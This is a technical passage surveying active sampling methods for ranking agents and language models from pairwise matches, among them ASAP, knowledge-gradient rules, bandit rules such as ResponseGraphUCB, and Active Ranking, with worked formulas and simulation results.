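ASAP, short for Active Sampling for Pairwise comparisons, is the method of Mikhailiuk and colleagues. It keeps the spanning tree and spends more computation on the belief. Its model follows the psychologist Louis Thurstone: each agent's performance in a match is its score plus Gaussian noise, and the higher performance wins. The belief about the score of agent i is a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the predicted probability that i beats j is

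Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / (√2 σᵢⱼ)), with σᵢⱼ² = σᵢ² + σⱼ² + β².

Here Φ is the cumulative standard Gaussian and β is the noise level, which they set to 1. Every score starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. If both scores were known exactly, an agent whose score was 1 higher would have a 76% chance of winning. With the starting variances, the same gap between the means gives a 69% chance.

ASAP computes the belief by approximate message passing, which it takes from TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for Xbox players. For each past match, the algorithm combines its beliefs about the two scores into a Gaussian for the difference in performance. The result of the match rules out one side of this Gaussian. If the difference had mean 0 and variance 1 and the first agent won, the remaining half has mean 0.80 and variance 0.36. The algorithm replaces that half with a full Gaussian of the same mean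 and variance, then passes the implied correction back to both scores. When an agent's score changes, its other results imply different scores for its opponents, so the corrections spread through the network of matches.

To value a pairing, ASAP adds each possible result to the record in turn and recomputes the whole belief. The gain is

P(i wins) × KL(belief if i wins ‖ current belief) + P(j wins) × KL(belief if j wins ‖ current belief),

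where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For one Gaussian score it equals

ln(σ/σ′) + [σ′² + (μ′ − μ)²] / (2σ²) − ½,

with primes marking the updated values, and ASAP adds these terms over all the agents. A result therefore counts as informative if it narrows the scores or moves them. An upset would move them a long way, but its low probability gives it little weight.

After t matches, computing one belief takes time proportional to n + t, so computing the gain for every pairing takes time proportional to n²(n + t). ASAP reduces this by skipping most pairings with a predictable winner. For each of an agent's pairings, it divides the underdog's probability of winning by the highest such probability among that agent's pairings, and uses the ratio as the chance of computing the gain. If an agent's closest pairing is 60–40 and another is 90–10, ASAP always computes the gain for the first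 and does so for the second a quarter of the time. Mikhailiuk and colleagues found that this avoided up to 80% of the computation without loss of accuracy.

ASAP also treats the scores as independent, which discards information that Li and colleagues keep in Σ. Suppose two agents have played only each other, so often that the difference between their scores is known exactly. Each score still has an exact variance of 0.25, because the pair's overall strength is uncertain. Adding the two variances, as if the scores were independent, gives the difference a variance of 0.5 instead of 0.

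### How ASAP compared with earlier methods

Mikhailiuk and colleagues simulated 20 items with scores spread evenly over a range of 1, 5 or 20, repeating each simulation 100 times. ASAP estimated the scores with substantially lower error than the other methods at all three ranges. A faster version, which updated only the two scores in each comparison, did about as well as the earlier methods. Most of ASAP's advantage therefore came from recomputing the beliefs about all the scores.

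The advantage was smaller for rank order. Methods based on information gain did not clearly beat simple sorting procedures such as Quicksort, although ASAP was still the best at the two narrower ranges and among the best at the widest. Mikhailiuk and colleagues explain that these methods aim to estimate scores accurately, not to recover the ranking. At the narrowest range, where even the best item beats the worst only about 76% of the time, ASAP compared all pairs almost equally often, so it behaves much like uniform sampling when the agents are closely matched.

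The spanning tree also affected accuracy. Without it, ASAP compared some items far more often than others, and its results worsened relative to the tree version as comparisons accumulated.

For 200 items, ASAP needed 7,065 comparisons to reduce the error in the scores to 0.15, while Hybrid-MST needed 10,550. At five seconds per comparison, that is 9.8 hours of judging for ASAP and 14.6 hours for Hybrid-MST. For 20 items, the times were 40 minutes for ASAP and 120 minutes for Hybrid-MST. On a CPU, ASAP took longer to choose a pair than the other information-gain methods tested, but on a GPU it was faster than the others were on a CPU.

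These simulations favoured ASAP in one respect, because they generated results from the same model and noise level that it assumes. In more demanding tests, Mikhailiuk and colleagues replayed two collections of human votes on the quality of distorted images and videos, and took the scores fitted to all the votes as the truth. ASAP came first on both. Hybrid-MST was close to ASAP's faster version, and Crowd-BT was among the weakest on the images.

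None of these tests used matches between agents. *GitRanking* (Sas, Capiluppi and colleagues, 2022) applied ASAP outside image quality, but to software topics, ordering 301 of them from general to specific. Pictures don't have strategies that work against one opponent and fail against another, so the image tests provide little evidence about games with cycles. Computing time also matters less for agents, because a delay of a few seconds is negligible before a 40-minute chess match but long for a person who votes every five seconds.

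### Language models and game agents

Recent evaluations of language models often maintain the same kind of belief as ASAP but choose matches in other ways. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) rates models with TrueSkill and updates the ratings for every pair of models in each round. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) also uses TrueSkill to rate 50 players, paired at random over 49 rounds.

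Adaptive choice is more common when each match takes substantial resources. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), coding agents set tasks for one another, and a newcomer to a finished tournament of 100 agents plays only 8 of them. The organisers pick these opponents with the sampling rule of Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena. Jayasinghe and colleagues choose comparisons with knowledge-gradient rules, which are based on the expected change in a measure of the final result.

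Among systems for game-playing models, the scheduler that Plomecka and colleagues describe for Game Arena is close to Hybrid-MST in its calculations. It fits Bradley-Terry ratings, with a penalty on extreme values, and computes the variance V of each rating difference d from the full covariance matrix. It then converts these into a confidence that the two models are in the right order,

q = Φ(|d| / √V),

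and requests fewer matches for a pairing as q rises above 0.95. A one-sided pairing soon needs no more matches under this rule, even if the size of the gap is still uncertain. Expected information gain about the ratings would continue to place some value on that pairing.

### What breaks the calculation

A wrong noise level makes the belief too narrow or too wide. Game Arena had this problem in two games played by teams of two. The scheduler paired each member of one team with each member of the other, so it recorded every match as four identical results. If we ignore the prior, this divides the estimated variance by four, so a lead of one standard error looks like two and q rises from 0.84 to 0.98.

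Plomecka and colleagues measured the effect in simulation. Among pairs with a q of at least 0.95, the scheduler ordered 1.68% wrongly in one game and 0.43% in the other. Counting each match once reduced these figures to 0.26% and 0.03%, but required about 50% more matches. Even the inflated error rates were below 5%, so the mistake had a limited effect on the order of those pairs.

Judges' errors also distort the scale. If a judge reverses 10% of verdicts at random, an agent that always deserves to win will win only 90% of the time. A plain Bradley-Terry fit then puts it at most about 382 Elo points ahead, however much better it is. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses this for generative models by estimating each rater's reliability along with item quality.

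Cycles are harder to repair, because more matches only make the evaluator more confident in ratings that still give wrong predictions. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) matched 20 language-model players against each other in board games and counted 93 cycles in Gomoku, 79 each in Reversi and tic-tac-toe, and 8 in chess. Each pair met only once per tournament, so chance explains some of these cycles. If 20 equally strong players all played each other once without draws, they would produce 285 cycles of three on average.

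When a single rating per agent cannot fit the win rates, the selection rule also affects the estimated ratings. Suppose i beats j 60% of the time, j beats k 60% of the time and i beats k 90% of the time. With equal numbers of matches in all three pairings, the best fit puts i about 263 Elo points above k. If the rule selects only the two close pairings, the gap is 141 points, and playing more matches does not remove the difference between the two estimates.

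Game Arena shows a similar effect with real models, whose strengths differ from game to game. Plomecka and colleagues simulated adding each model as a newcomer to the others. The scheduler gave it mostly close opponents, which pulled its overall rating towards the middle of the field. The three top models ended 61 to 71 points below the ratings they had from the full data. Replacing the random results with their expected values changed no model's final rating by more than 2.5 points, so sampling noise was not the cause.

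A prior that is too narrow keeps the estimated ratings too close together. If an agent wins all ten matches against an opponent of known, average strength, a prior with a standard deviation of 174 Elo points gives it an estimated lead of 284 points. Halving the standard deviation reduces that lead to 136 points, which implies a 69% chance of winning the next match. The narrower prior also leaves too little uncertainty about the gap, so the evaluator will underestimate how much they would learn from another such match. Enough data can overcome a narrow prior. ASAP's prior was much too narrow for scores ranging up to 20, but ASAP still had the lowest error in that simulation.

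Overconfidence about the judges can be much more damaging. Chen and colleagues ran simulations in which Crowd-BT started with a prior that judges are right about 91% of the time. When the judges were right only a third of the time, accuracy averaged 0.25 over the course of sampling with γ set to 0, far worse than guessing. Estimating the prior from five comparisons with known answers raised the average to 0.81.

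## Rules that aim at the ranking instead of the ratings

A more precise rating does not always improve a ranking. Suppose two leading agents are 20 Elo points apart, with a standard deviation of 30 points on the difference, and a newcomer is about 600 points behind, with a standard deviation of 150. A match between the newcomer and a leader would give roughly four times as much information about the ratings as a match between the leaders, but the newcomer would almost certainly stay last. A match between the leaders would help settle their order, which still has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. ASAP also chooses matches to improve the scores, and its advantage over earlier methods was smaller for rank order than for the scores.

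### The knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient is how much one more observation is expected to improve an evaluator's decision if sampling stops right after it. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, define it for a person choosing the best of several options. With no further observations, that person would choose the option with the highest estimate. Observing option x may change the estimates, and therefore the highest one. The knowledge gradient of x is the expected value of the new highest estimate minus the current highest estimate, and the rule observes the option with the largest knowledge gradient.

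With independent Gaussian beliefs, the calculation is short. Let σ̃² be the amount by which one observation would reduce the variance of the belief about x. Let Δ be the distance between the estimate for x and the best estimate among the other options. The knowledge gradient is then

σ̃ [φ(ζ) + ζ Φ(ζ)], with ζ = −Δ/σ̃,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative form. Powell and Ryzhov work through five options with a noise variance of 1:

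| Option | Estimate | Variance of belief | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 22 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 24 | 25 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 26 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 28 | 16 | 0.75 |

The leader, option 5, has the highest knowledge gradient because a poor reading could drop it from first place. Option 3 has a lower estimate than option 4 but a higher knowledge gradient, because its larger variance gives it a better chance of overtaking the leader. Expected information gain about the values would be the same for options 1 and 5, at 2.04 bits each, because their variances are equal.

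The rule is optimal by construction when only one observation remains, and it finds the best option if the number of observations grows without limit. Powell and Ryzhov caution that it may not be the best rule for a number of observations between these extremes.

For a full ranking, a natural target is the expected number of pairs that the reported ranking puts in the right order. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) proposes a knowledge gradient rule for this target. To value a match exactly, the evaluator must find the best ranking under the current belief and again after each possible result. This is hard because ten agents have 3,628,800 possible orders and the most likely orders of individual pairs can contradict one another. The method therefore uses a quick approximation of the improvement. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Design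 for Rank Aggregation* (2017) aims to minimize the expected Kendall-tau distance plus a constant c times the expected number of comparisons.

### Three versions for a Bradley-Terry belief

In October 2026, Jayasinghe and colleagues proposed three knowledge-gradient rules for ranking schoolwork. For every possible match, the evaluator averages a measure of progress over both results, and the rules differ only in which measure they use.

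KG-Tau picks the match that would change the ranking most on average, measured by the normalised Kendall-tau distance between the rankings before and after the match. A larger change does not necessarily make the ranking more accurate. For example, a match between two equal agents that keep swapping places would score highly, although no swap brings the ranking closer to the truth.

For KG-Entropy, the evaluator works out each agent's probability of finishing in each position, computes the entropy of each agent's probabilities and averages it over the agents. The evaluator then picks the match expected to reduce this average the most. This average can differ from the entropy of the whole order. If A and B are equally likely to be first and C is certainly last, the order has 1 bit of entropy, but the three agents have 1, 1 and 0 bits, an average of 0.67. Jayasinghe and colleagues state that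 new data always reduce the entropy, but a surprising result can raise it.

KG-SSR takes its name from scale separation reliability, a measure that school assessors use to judge whether a set of comparisons has separated the essays well. In this version it is

SSR = 1 − (average variance of the ratings) / (variance of the estimated ratings).

The numerator is the average uncertainty about a single agent, and the denominator is the spread between agents. The value approaches 1 when the agents are far apart relative to the uncertainty, and it is negative when the uncertainty exceeds the spread. The rule picks the match that is expected to raise this value the most.

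A high SSR does not guarantee a correct order. If four agents have estimated ratings of 2, 2, −2 and −2, each with a variance of 0.25, the SSR is 0.94. But the two agents with the same estimate are equally likely to be in either order, so on average one of the six pairs will be wrong. SSR has also performed poorly when matches were chosen adaptively. According to *A Bayesian active learning approach to comparative judgement within education assessment* (Gray, Rahat and colleagues, 2024), an earlier school system repeatedly paired similar essays, and in some experiments its SSR correlated only weakly with true reliability.

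### Two rules called entropy selection

The experiment also included a simpler rule that selects the most uncertain pairing without considering what a match would change. Jayasinghe and colleagues give no formula for it, but they describe the pairing with the highest entropy as one where Pr(A ≻ B) = 0.5. Elsewhere they define Pr(A ≻ B) as the probability that A has the higher rating, so by that definition the rule selects the pairing for which this probability is closest to 0.5.

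Gray and colleagues had used a different calculation under the same name. Their model gives each pairing its own win rate and represents the belief about that rate as a Beta distribution that starts out flat. They select the pairing whose belief has the highest entropy and break ties at random. An unplayed pairing always has higher entropy than a played one, so the rule plays every pairing once before repeating any. Later it roughly equalises the variances of the beliefs, so a pairing that one agent wins 90% of the time gets about 36% as many matches as an even one. Gray and colleagues remark that the process may resemble a round robin.

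The 2026 results show that the Bradley-Terry version does not use this calculation. In one test with 15 items and 450 comparisons, entropy selection left about half of the 105 pairings unplayed, whereas the Beta rule would have played all of them within the first 105 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry version's uncertainty must therefore come from the shared ratings.

Selecting the pairing whose order is most uncertain can give a different match from selecting the one whose next result is most uncertain. Suppose one pairing has an estimated gap of 35 Elo points with a standard deviation of 35, and another has a gap of 87 with a standard deviation of 174. The probability that the leader is really better is 84% in the first pairing and 69% in the second, so a rule based on the order selects the second. The leader's chance of winning the next match is about 55% in the first and 60% in the second,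 so a rule based on the result selects the first.

### Updating the belief in one step

The three knowledge-gradient rules require an updated belief for both possible results of every pairing, and a new sampling run for each update would take too long. Jayasinghe and colleagues instead treat the current belief about the ratings as a Gaussian with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, and update it with a formula.

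1. For a match between i and j, compute the mean and variance of the rating difference, m = μᵢ − μⱼ and v = Σᵢᵢ + Σⱼⱼ − 2Σᵢⱼ.
2. Replace the logistic curve with a cumulative Gaussian whose noise variance is 8/π. With s² = v + 8/π, the probability that i wins is Φ(m/s).
3. Set y to 1 if i wins and −1 if j wins. Compute u = ym/s and β = φ(u)/Φ(u), which is larger for more surprising results.
4. Let c be the vector of covariances between each agent's rating and the difference between i and j. The updated belief has

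μ′ = μ + y(β/s)c and Σ′ = Σ − [β(β + u)/s²]ccᵀ.

Suppose A, B and C all start with a rating of 0 and a variance of 1, and A beats B. Then v is 2, s is 2.13 and β is 0.80. A's rating rises by 0.37, or 65 Elo points, and B's falls by the same amount. The variances of A and B both fall to 0.86, and C's rating does not change. The ratings of A and B now have a covariance of 0.14, because the match gave information about the difference between them but not about their average. If B then beats C, the same formula also raises A's rating.

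The one-step formula does not reprocess earlier matches, so the computation needed to evaluate a pairing does not grow with the length of the match record. ASAP, by contrast, recomputes the belief from the whole record for each imagined result.

The evaluator should weight each updated belief by the probability of the result that leads to it, as in step 2. The printed formula for KG-Tau instead uses the probability that i has the higher rating, which can be very different. With a lead of 87 Elo points and a standard deviation of 55, the leader has a 94% probability of being better but only a 62% chance of winning the next match. A program that followed the printed formula would weight an upset at 6% instead of 38%, even though an upset is the only result that can swap two neighbours in the ranking.

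### The experiment

Jayasinghe and colleagues tested the rules on artificial items. They drew each item's ability from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 15 marks. For each comparison they added noise to both abilities, and the higher total won. They varied the number of items from 5 to 25, the number of comparisons per item from 5 to 30 and the standard deviation of the noise from almost 0 to 10 marks, which gave 100 settings. In each setting they ran every rule on the same 50 sets of items. They scored the final ranking by its normalised Kendall-tau distance from the truth and counted how often one rule did significantly worse than another.

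Besides the four rules above, they tried random pairing and a round robin. They combined all six with both the Bradley-Terry model and the older model of separate win rates. The Bradley-Terry model did better at every noise level, and they used it to compare the rules.

Plain entropy selection was the best rule at every noise level up to 5 marks. At 5 marks, which the paper describes as closest to real marking, KG-SSR was a close second, KG-Tau was third and KG-Entropy was the worst. Entropy selection's lead shrank as the noise grew, and KG-SSR overtook it at 10 marks.

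The best rules differed little in accuracy. With ten items and 100 comparisons, entropy selection and KG-SSR both had a median distance of 0.04 at 5 marks of noise, or about two wrong pairs out of 45. At 10 marks, the median was 0.09 for entropy selection (about four wrong pairs) and 0.07 for KG-SSR (about three).

Jayasinghe and colleagues attribute the reversal to how noisy the results are. When results are reliable, an uncertain pairing is worth playing. When they are noisy, entropy selection keeps returning to pairings that stay uncertain whatever the results, while KG-SSR chooses matches to separate the items. Another of their tests complicates this explanation. They replaced a share of the results with coin tosses and recorded how large the share could be before the median distance exceeded 0.10. At 10 marks of noise, entropy selection tolerated 20% and KG-SSR none. Entropy selection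 also overtook KG-SSR at this noise level when they scored the estimated probabilities of each item's rank instead of a single order.

The success of entropy selection conflicts with the argument that Jayasinghe and colleagues give for knowledge-gradient rules. In their example, A and B are clearly the best two of five items, but it is not known which of them is better. E has a 90% chance of losing to either of them, and C and E have never met. They argue that entropy selection might choose C against E, because the model gives even odds to an unplayed pairing, while a knowledge-gradient rule would choose A against B, because that match could improve the order more.

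That flaw comes from modelling each pairing separately. A Bradley-Terry model includes the indirect evidence that the example leaves out, because each agent has one rating across all its pairings. E's losses to A and B lower its rating, which makes C the favourite against E before they meet. If C's estimated lead is 1.5 times its standard deviation, there is a 93% probability that C is better, and the order of C and E has an entropy of 0.35 bits, compared with 1 bit for A and B. Entropy selection would then choose A against B as well.

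*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) had earlier found a similar pattern among rules for choosing which options to show a person to learn their preferences. Replacing the knowledge gradient with an entropy rule reduced accuracy only slightly. The entropy rule also needed less computation, and could consider 149 alternatives in the time the knowledge gradient took to consider 15. The knowledge gradient had an advantage when answers were very noisy or much was already known. It then favoured questions with two options over questions with three, and these reduced the final error faster.

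The 2026 experiment was motivated by school assessment, and its results may not carry over fully to agents. Each artificial item has a single ability, so there can be no cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. The contests were also less close than many between agents. Ten abilities with a standard deviation of 15 marks lie about 5 marks apart on average, so at the highest noise level the better of two neighbouring items wins about 64% of the time. Between two good agents, the better one may win 55% of the time or less. Such contests are noisier than any in the experiment, where KG-SSR had begun to win as noise increased.

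### When the ranking is sure to converge

An adaptive rule might settle on a few pairings, neglect the rest and never correct an early mistake. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, no two ratings are equal, and every pairing keeps a positive share of the matches however long sampling continues. Under these conditions, the belief concentrates on the true ratings, and the probability it gives to the true order tends to 1.

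The proof holds even if each match is chosen using all earlier results, because its result still follows the pairing's true win probability. Any wrong set of ratings predicts the wrong win probability for at least one pairing. If that pairing keeps a positive share of the matches, the evidence against those ratings grows in proportion to the total number of matches, and the probability of those ratings shrinks exponentially.

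Greedy rules may break the condition on shares. In the test with 15 items, 30 comparisons per item and 5 marks of noise, entropy selection had covered only 49% of the pairings by the end, and KG-SSR 66%. Jayasinghe and colleagues then chose 20% of comparisons at random and the rest by the rule. Coverage rose to 72% for entropy selection and 81% for KG-SSR.

The theorem concerns the long run, so coverage below 100% does not contradict it. When 20% of choices are random, each of the 105 pairings receives at least 0.19% of the matches in the long run. Over 450 comparisons, that averages less than one random match per pairing, so some pairings have not had one yet.

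KG-Tau and KG-Entropy covered 99% of the pairings without any random choices, and Jayasinghe and colleagues conclude that both satisfy the condition. A finite run cannot establish this, because a pairing might appear once and never again. Purely random pairing would cover about 98.7% of the pairings in 450 comparisons, so KG-Entropy spread its comparisons at least as widely as random pairing, while the most successful rule concentrated on half of the pairings. This casts doubt on their explanation that KG-Entropy did poorly because it exploits too much and explores too little.

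The greedy rules still converged on the right order in these simulations, and their final rankings were as good as, or slightly better than, those from rules with random choices. Giving every pairing a positive share of the matches is sufficient for this convergence but not necessary, because a Bradley-Terry model can order two agents through shared opponents. This inference fails when agents can form cycles, and random choices are then also useful for testing pairings whose results would otherwise only be inferred from the model.

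A second part of the theorem is that the belief becomes Gaussian and narrows in proportion to one over the square root of the number of matches, provided the average Fisher information per match converges. Random choices alone do not guarantee this convergence, which matters for confidence intervals after adaptive sampling.

### Why a one-step rule can stall

Suppose A leads B by 55 wins to 45, and the evaluator began by treating every win rate as equally likely. There is a 16% chance that ranking A above B is wrong. But A will still lead after the next match even if B wins it, so a rule that counts only changes of order gives that match a value of zero.

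Measuring the expected accuracy of the reported order leads to the same result. If A wins, the probability that A is better rises to 86.2%, and if B wins, it falls to 81.4%. A's predicted chance of winning is 54.9%, so the average is 0.549 × 86.2% + 0.451 × 81.4% = 84%, the same as before the match. By Bayes' rule, the average updated probability always equals the current one, so expected accuracy can rise only if some result would make the evaluator report a different order. The expected information gain about which agent is better is still positive, because entropy responds to any change in the probability.

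Once every pairing reaches this condition, all matches have a value of zero, and the program's tie-breaking method decides which pairing is played next. If it breaks ties at random, the rule becomes random pairing, which could explain KG-Tau's wide coverage. If it always takes the first pairing on its list, it may play that pairing forever. KG-Entropy and KG-SSR do not stall like this, because their measures also respond to results that leave the order unchanged.

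The problem is milder when observations are Gaussian, because a large enough surprise is always possible, so the value is never exactly zero, though it can be very close. Powell and Ryzhov consider an option 5 units behind the leader, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for the belief and 2.5 for the noise. By their formula, one observation is worth about 5 × 10⁻¹², while ten are worth about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, several million times as much. As the number of observations grows, the value of information follows an S-curve, almost flat at first and then steep.

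Their remedy is to value several repeats of the same observation together. In the 55–45 pairing, 100 more matches have about a 7% chance of putting B ahead, so the block has a positive value even though its first match has none. Rashid and colleagues use repeated results in a similar way for α-Rank. Policies that looked further ahead also did better in *Budgeted Learning of Naive-Bayes Classifiers* (2012) than a greedy rule that minimised the expected loss after one step. A simpler policy in that paper, Biased Robin, repeats an action for as long as it keeps reducing the estimated loss, then moves on to the next.

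If a few observations of an agent are worth almost nothing but many are worth a lot, spreading a small budget evenly across agents can waste it. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* finds that, among many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some and concentrate on the others. An evaluator can do this when looking for one good agent, but not when publishing a full ranking, which must include every agent.

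## Bandit rules that sample until confidence intervals separate

A bandit rule keeps an estimate and a confidence interval for each option and uses them to decide what to sample next, without computing the expected information gain from the next match. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who must keep choosing which of several slot machines, once called one-armed bandits, to play without knowing their average payouts.

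### Earning rewards or finding an answer

Some bandit rules aim for the largest total reward. The best known, UCB (upper confidence bound), plays the option whose confidence interval has the highest upper limit. That limit can be high because the option has done well or because it has had few trials, so UCB mostly plays the leading option but occasionally returns to those it has rarely tried. Researchers judge such rules by cumulative regret, the total reward lost by not playing the best option every time.

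Minimizing regret is a poor aim when estimating a ranking, because it gives most of the matches to the strongest agent. Suppose three agents play a fixed opponent and win 70%, 30% and 25% of their matches. A standard version of UCB adds √(2 ln t / n) to each agent's win rate, where t is the total number of matches and n is the number that agent has played, and picks the agent with the highest sum to play next. After 10,000 matches, the two weaker agents will have played roughly 94 and 76, and the leader nearly all the rest. The results then have about a 23% chance of putting the two weaker agents in the wrong order. Uniform sampling would give each agent about 3,333 matches, which makes that error very unlikely.

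Pure-exploration rules are judged only on their final answer, not on payouts along the way. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) distinguishes two versions. With a fixed budget, the evaluator sets the number of matches, and the rule is designed to minimise the chance of error. A fixed-confidence rule is designed to stop as early as possible while keeping the chance of error within a limit the evaluator sets.

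Low cumulative regret conflicts with a reliable final answer even when the evaluator wants only the best option. Simple regret is the expected shortfall of the option recommended at the end. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), it is always at least exp(−C × cumulative regret) for some positive constant C. UCB's cumulative regret grows logarithmically with the number of matches, so this lower bound on its simple regret falls only as a power of that number, whereas simple regret under uniform sampling falls exponentially. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) therefore treats uniform sampling as a good benchmark for long runs.

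In a dueling bandit, the evaluator picks two agents and sees only which one wins. *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2022) defines the regret of a match as the best agent's rating minus the average rating of the two agents playing. If three agents have ratings of 2, 1 and −1, a match between the top two has a regret of 0.5 and a match between the bottom two has a regret of 2. A match has no regret only when the best agent plays itself, which gives no information.

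*Duel-Evolve* (2026) uses a dueling-bandit rule called Double Thompson Sampling to search for the best candidate. The rule draws each of the two opponents with probability equal to its chance of being the best under a Bradley-Terry belief, so two candidates that each have a 1% chance would meet about once in 5,000 rounds. This suits a search for one winner but leaves the order of the others largely unknown.

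### ResponseGraphUCB

Rowland and colleagues designed a pure-exploration rule, ResponseGraphUCB, for α-Rank. When α is infinite, α-Rank depends only on which payoff is larger in each comparison, so the evaluator can stop measuring a payoff once its comparisons are settled.

They use a general form of α-Rank in which each seat in the game has its own population. The random walk moves between line-ups of one agent per seat, replacing one agent at a time. For each possible replacement, the evaluator must know whether the new agent earns more than the old one against the same opponent. Ten agents in a two-player game form 100 line-ups. Each of the two seats has 45 pairs of agents to compare against each of ten opponents, for a total of 900 comparisons. The single-population form described earlier needs only the favourite in each of the 45 pairings.

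The procedure is:

1. List all the comparisons.
2. Choose a line-up from an unresolved comparison and play one match.
3. Update the line-up's average payoff and confidence interval.
4. Remove every comparison whose two intervals no longer overlap.
5. Repeat until the list is empty, then compute α-Rank from the average payoffs.

Rowland and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the line-up in step 2:

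- Uniform sampling draws at random from all line-ups that still have an unresolved comparison.
- Uniform-exhaustive sampling draws one unresolved comparison and plays its two line-ups until it is resolved.
- Valence-weighted sampling favours line-ups with many unresolved comparisons, in proportion to the square of that number.
- Count-weighted sampling picks the line-up with the fewest matches so far.

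They also tried two standard intervals. The Hoeffding interval extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) on either side of a win rate after n matches, where δ is the allowed chance of error. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities of win counts and is narrower, especially when one agent wins most of the matches. After 95 wins in 100 matches, the 95% Hoeffding interval runs from 81% to 100%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval from 89% to 98%. Each has a relaxed version that counts a comparison as resolved while the intervals still overlap slightly, which needs fewer matches but loses the error guarantee.

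### The guarantee and its price

If the evaluator sets δ to 0.1, the strict versions get every comparison right with a probability of at least 90%. An ordinary 95% interval would not be enough, because the rule checks many intervals after every match and a single early mistake can remove a comparison for good. The proof therefore divides δ among all the comparisons and all the times at which the rule might check them. When a comparison has had t matches in total, each interval's share of the error is

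6δ / (π² L t³),

where L is the number of line-ups times the number of possible single replacements from each. Added up over all checks and comparisons, these shares come to δ. The proof does not depend on how the rule chooses line-ups.

For ten agents and two seats, L is 100 × 18 = 1,800. With δ at 0.1 and 100 matches in a comparison, each interval's share of δ is about 3 in 100 billion, so the intervals are very wide. Even if one agent always wins and the other always loses, Hoeffding intervals take 50 matches on each side to separate, and Clopper-Pearson intervals take 35.

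Closer payoffs take far longer. Let Δ be the smallest gap between two payoffs in any comparison. Rowland and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the rule stops once every line-up has had a number of matches of the order of

(1/Δ²) log(1/(δΔ)).

Halving the smallest gap slightly more than quadruples this number. An evaluator who knew Δ beforehand could use uniform sampling instead. With a smallest gap of 0.05 and a δ of 0.1, uniform sampling would require about 6,640 matches for each of the 100 line-ups, by another of their bounds. ResponseGraphUCB does not require Δ as an input, and it stops playing a line-up once all comparisons involving that line-up are settled.

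Rowland and colleagues exclude exact ties, because no rule is guaranteed to resolve them in finite time. The four-agent game with two good and two bad agents contains such ties. G1 and G2 both always beat B1, so their payoffs against it are equal, and the general form of ResponseGraphUCB would never finish comparing them. The single-population form would never determine which of B1 and B2 is more likely to win against the other. Neither tie affects which agent α-Rank ranks first, but the rule has to resolve every comparison on its list before stopping.

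### Results in simulated games

Rowland and colleagues tested the rule on randomly generated two-player games, a soccer game with ten trained agents, and three-player Kuhn poker with three agents per seat. In each case they simulated noisy match results from a known payoff table.

The random games excluded payoffs very close to 50% because those would have needed too many matches. As expected, Clopper-Pearson intervals needed fewer matches than Hoeffding intervals in these games. The relaxed Clopper-Pearson version needed roughly a tenth as many matches as the other versions and still made reasonably few errors.

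Soccer was much harder. The limit was 100,000 matches, an average of 1,000 per line-up, and all the strict versions reached it. Uniform-exhaustive sampling with a very small δ did badly because it used most of the matches on a handful of line-ups and left the other comparisons unsettled. A larger δ made each decision less reliable but spread the matches over more line-ups, which reduced the total number of errors. When the number of matches is limited, setting δ very low can therefore make the overall result worse.

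The choice of δ had no visible effect on the soccer ranking error. In poker, a smaller δ was associated with a smaller ranking error, although results varied more between runs. Rowland and colleagues suggest that this is because more payoff gaps in poker are close to zero.

Using the known structure of a game can save more matches than using a better confidence interval. In one example with two agents, the rule needed 244 matches when it treated the expected scores of all four line-ups as unknown. It needed only 20 when it used the game's symmetry, which meant that an agent's expected score against its own copy was 50% and that each result between the two agents also counted for the reversed seating.

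### Active ranking by average win rate

Heckel and colleagues' Active Ranking algorithm estimates each agent's average win rate against the rest of the field, instead of a separate win rate for each pairing. In each round, every agent whose place is still unsettled plays one match against a random opponent. Settled agents remain available as opponents because the average covers the whole field.

To find the top k, the algorithm compares estimated scores after each round. An agent joins the top group when its score exceeds that of the agent in place k+1 by at least 4α_t, and joins the bottom group when it falls at least 4α_t below the agent in place k. The algorithm then stops scheduling matches for that agent and adjusts k for those that remain. For n agents after t rounds, the margin uses

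α_t = √(log(125 n log(1.12t)/δ) / t).

The same method also works for a full ranking.

This margin is very cautious. With ten agents and a δ of 0.1, it takes about 18,800 rounds to shrink below a gap of 0.1 between two scores. Heckel and colleagues found that smaller constants still kept errors below the target, and the constants they used to compare algorithms reduce the number to about 760 rounds.

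Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, finding the top k takes

Σ 1/(τᵢ − τₖ₊₁)² + Σ 1/(τₖ − τᵢ)²

matches, where τᵢ is the score of the agent in place i. The first sum covers the top k agents, and the second covers the others. Each agent's term is one over the square of its distance from the boundary, so agents far from the boundary add little. Heckel and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, again up to logarithmic factors, for games in which no win rate is close to 0 or 1.

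Suppose ten agents have scores 0.05 apart. For finding the best agent, the sum is about 1,016, compared with n/(τₖ − τₖ₊₁)², or 4,000, for random pairing, so adaptive sampling needs about a quarter as many matches. For a full ranking, every agent is 0.05 from its nearest neighbour, so the sum is also 4,000 and adaptive sampling saves little when the gaps are equal. If neighbouring scores differ by about 1/n, finding the top k takes on the order of n² matches with adaptive sampling and n³ with random pairing, so the saving grows with the number of agents.

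### Why a rating model saves so little

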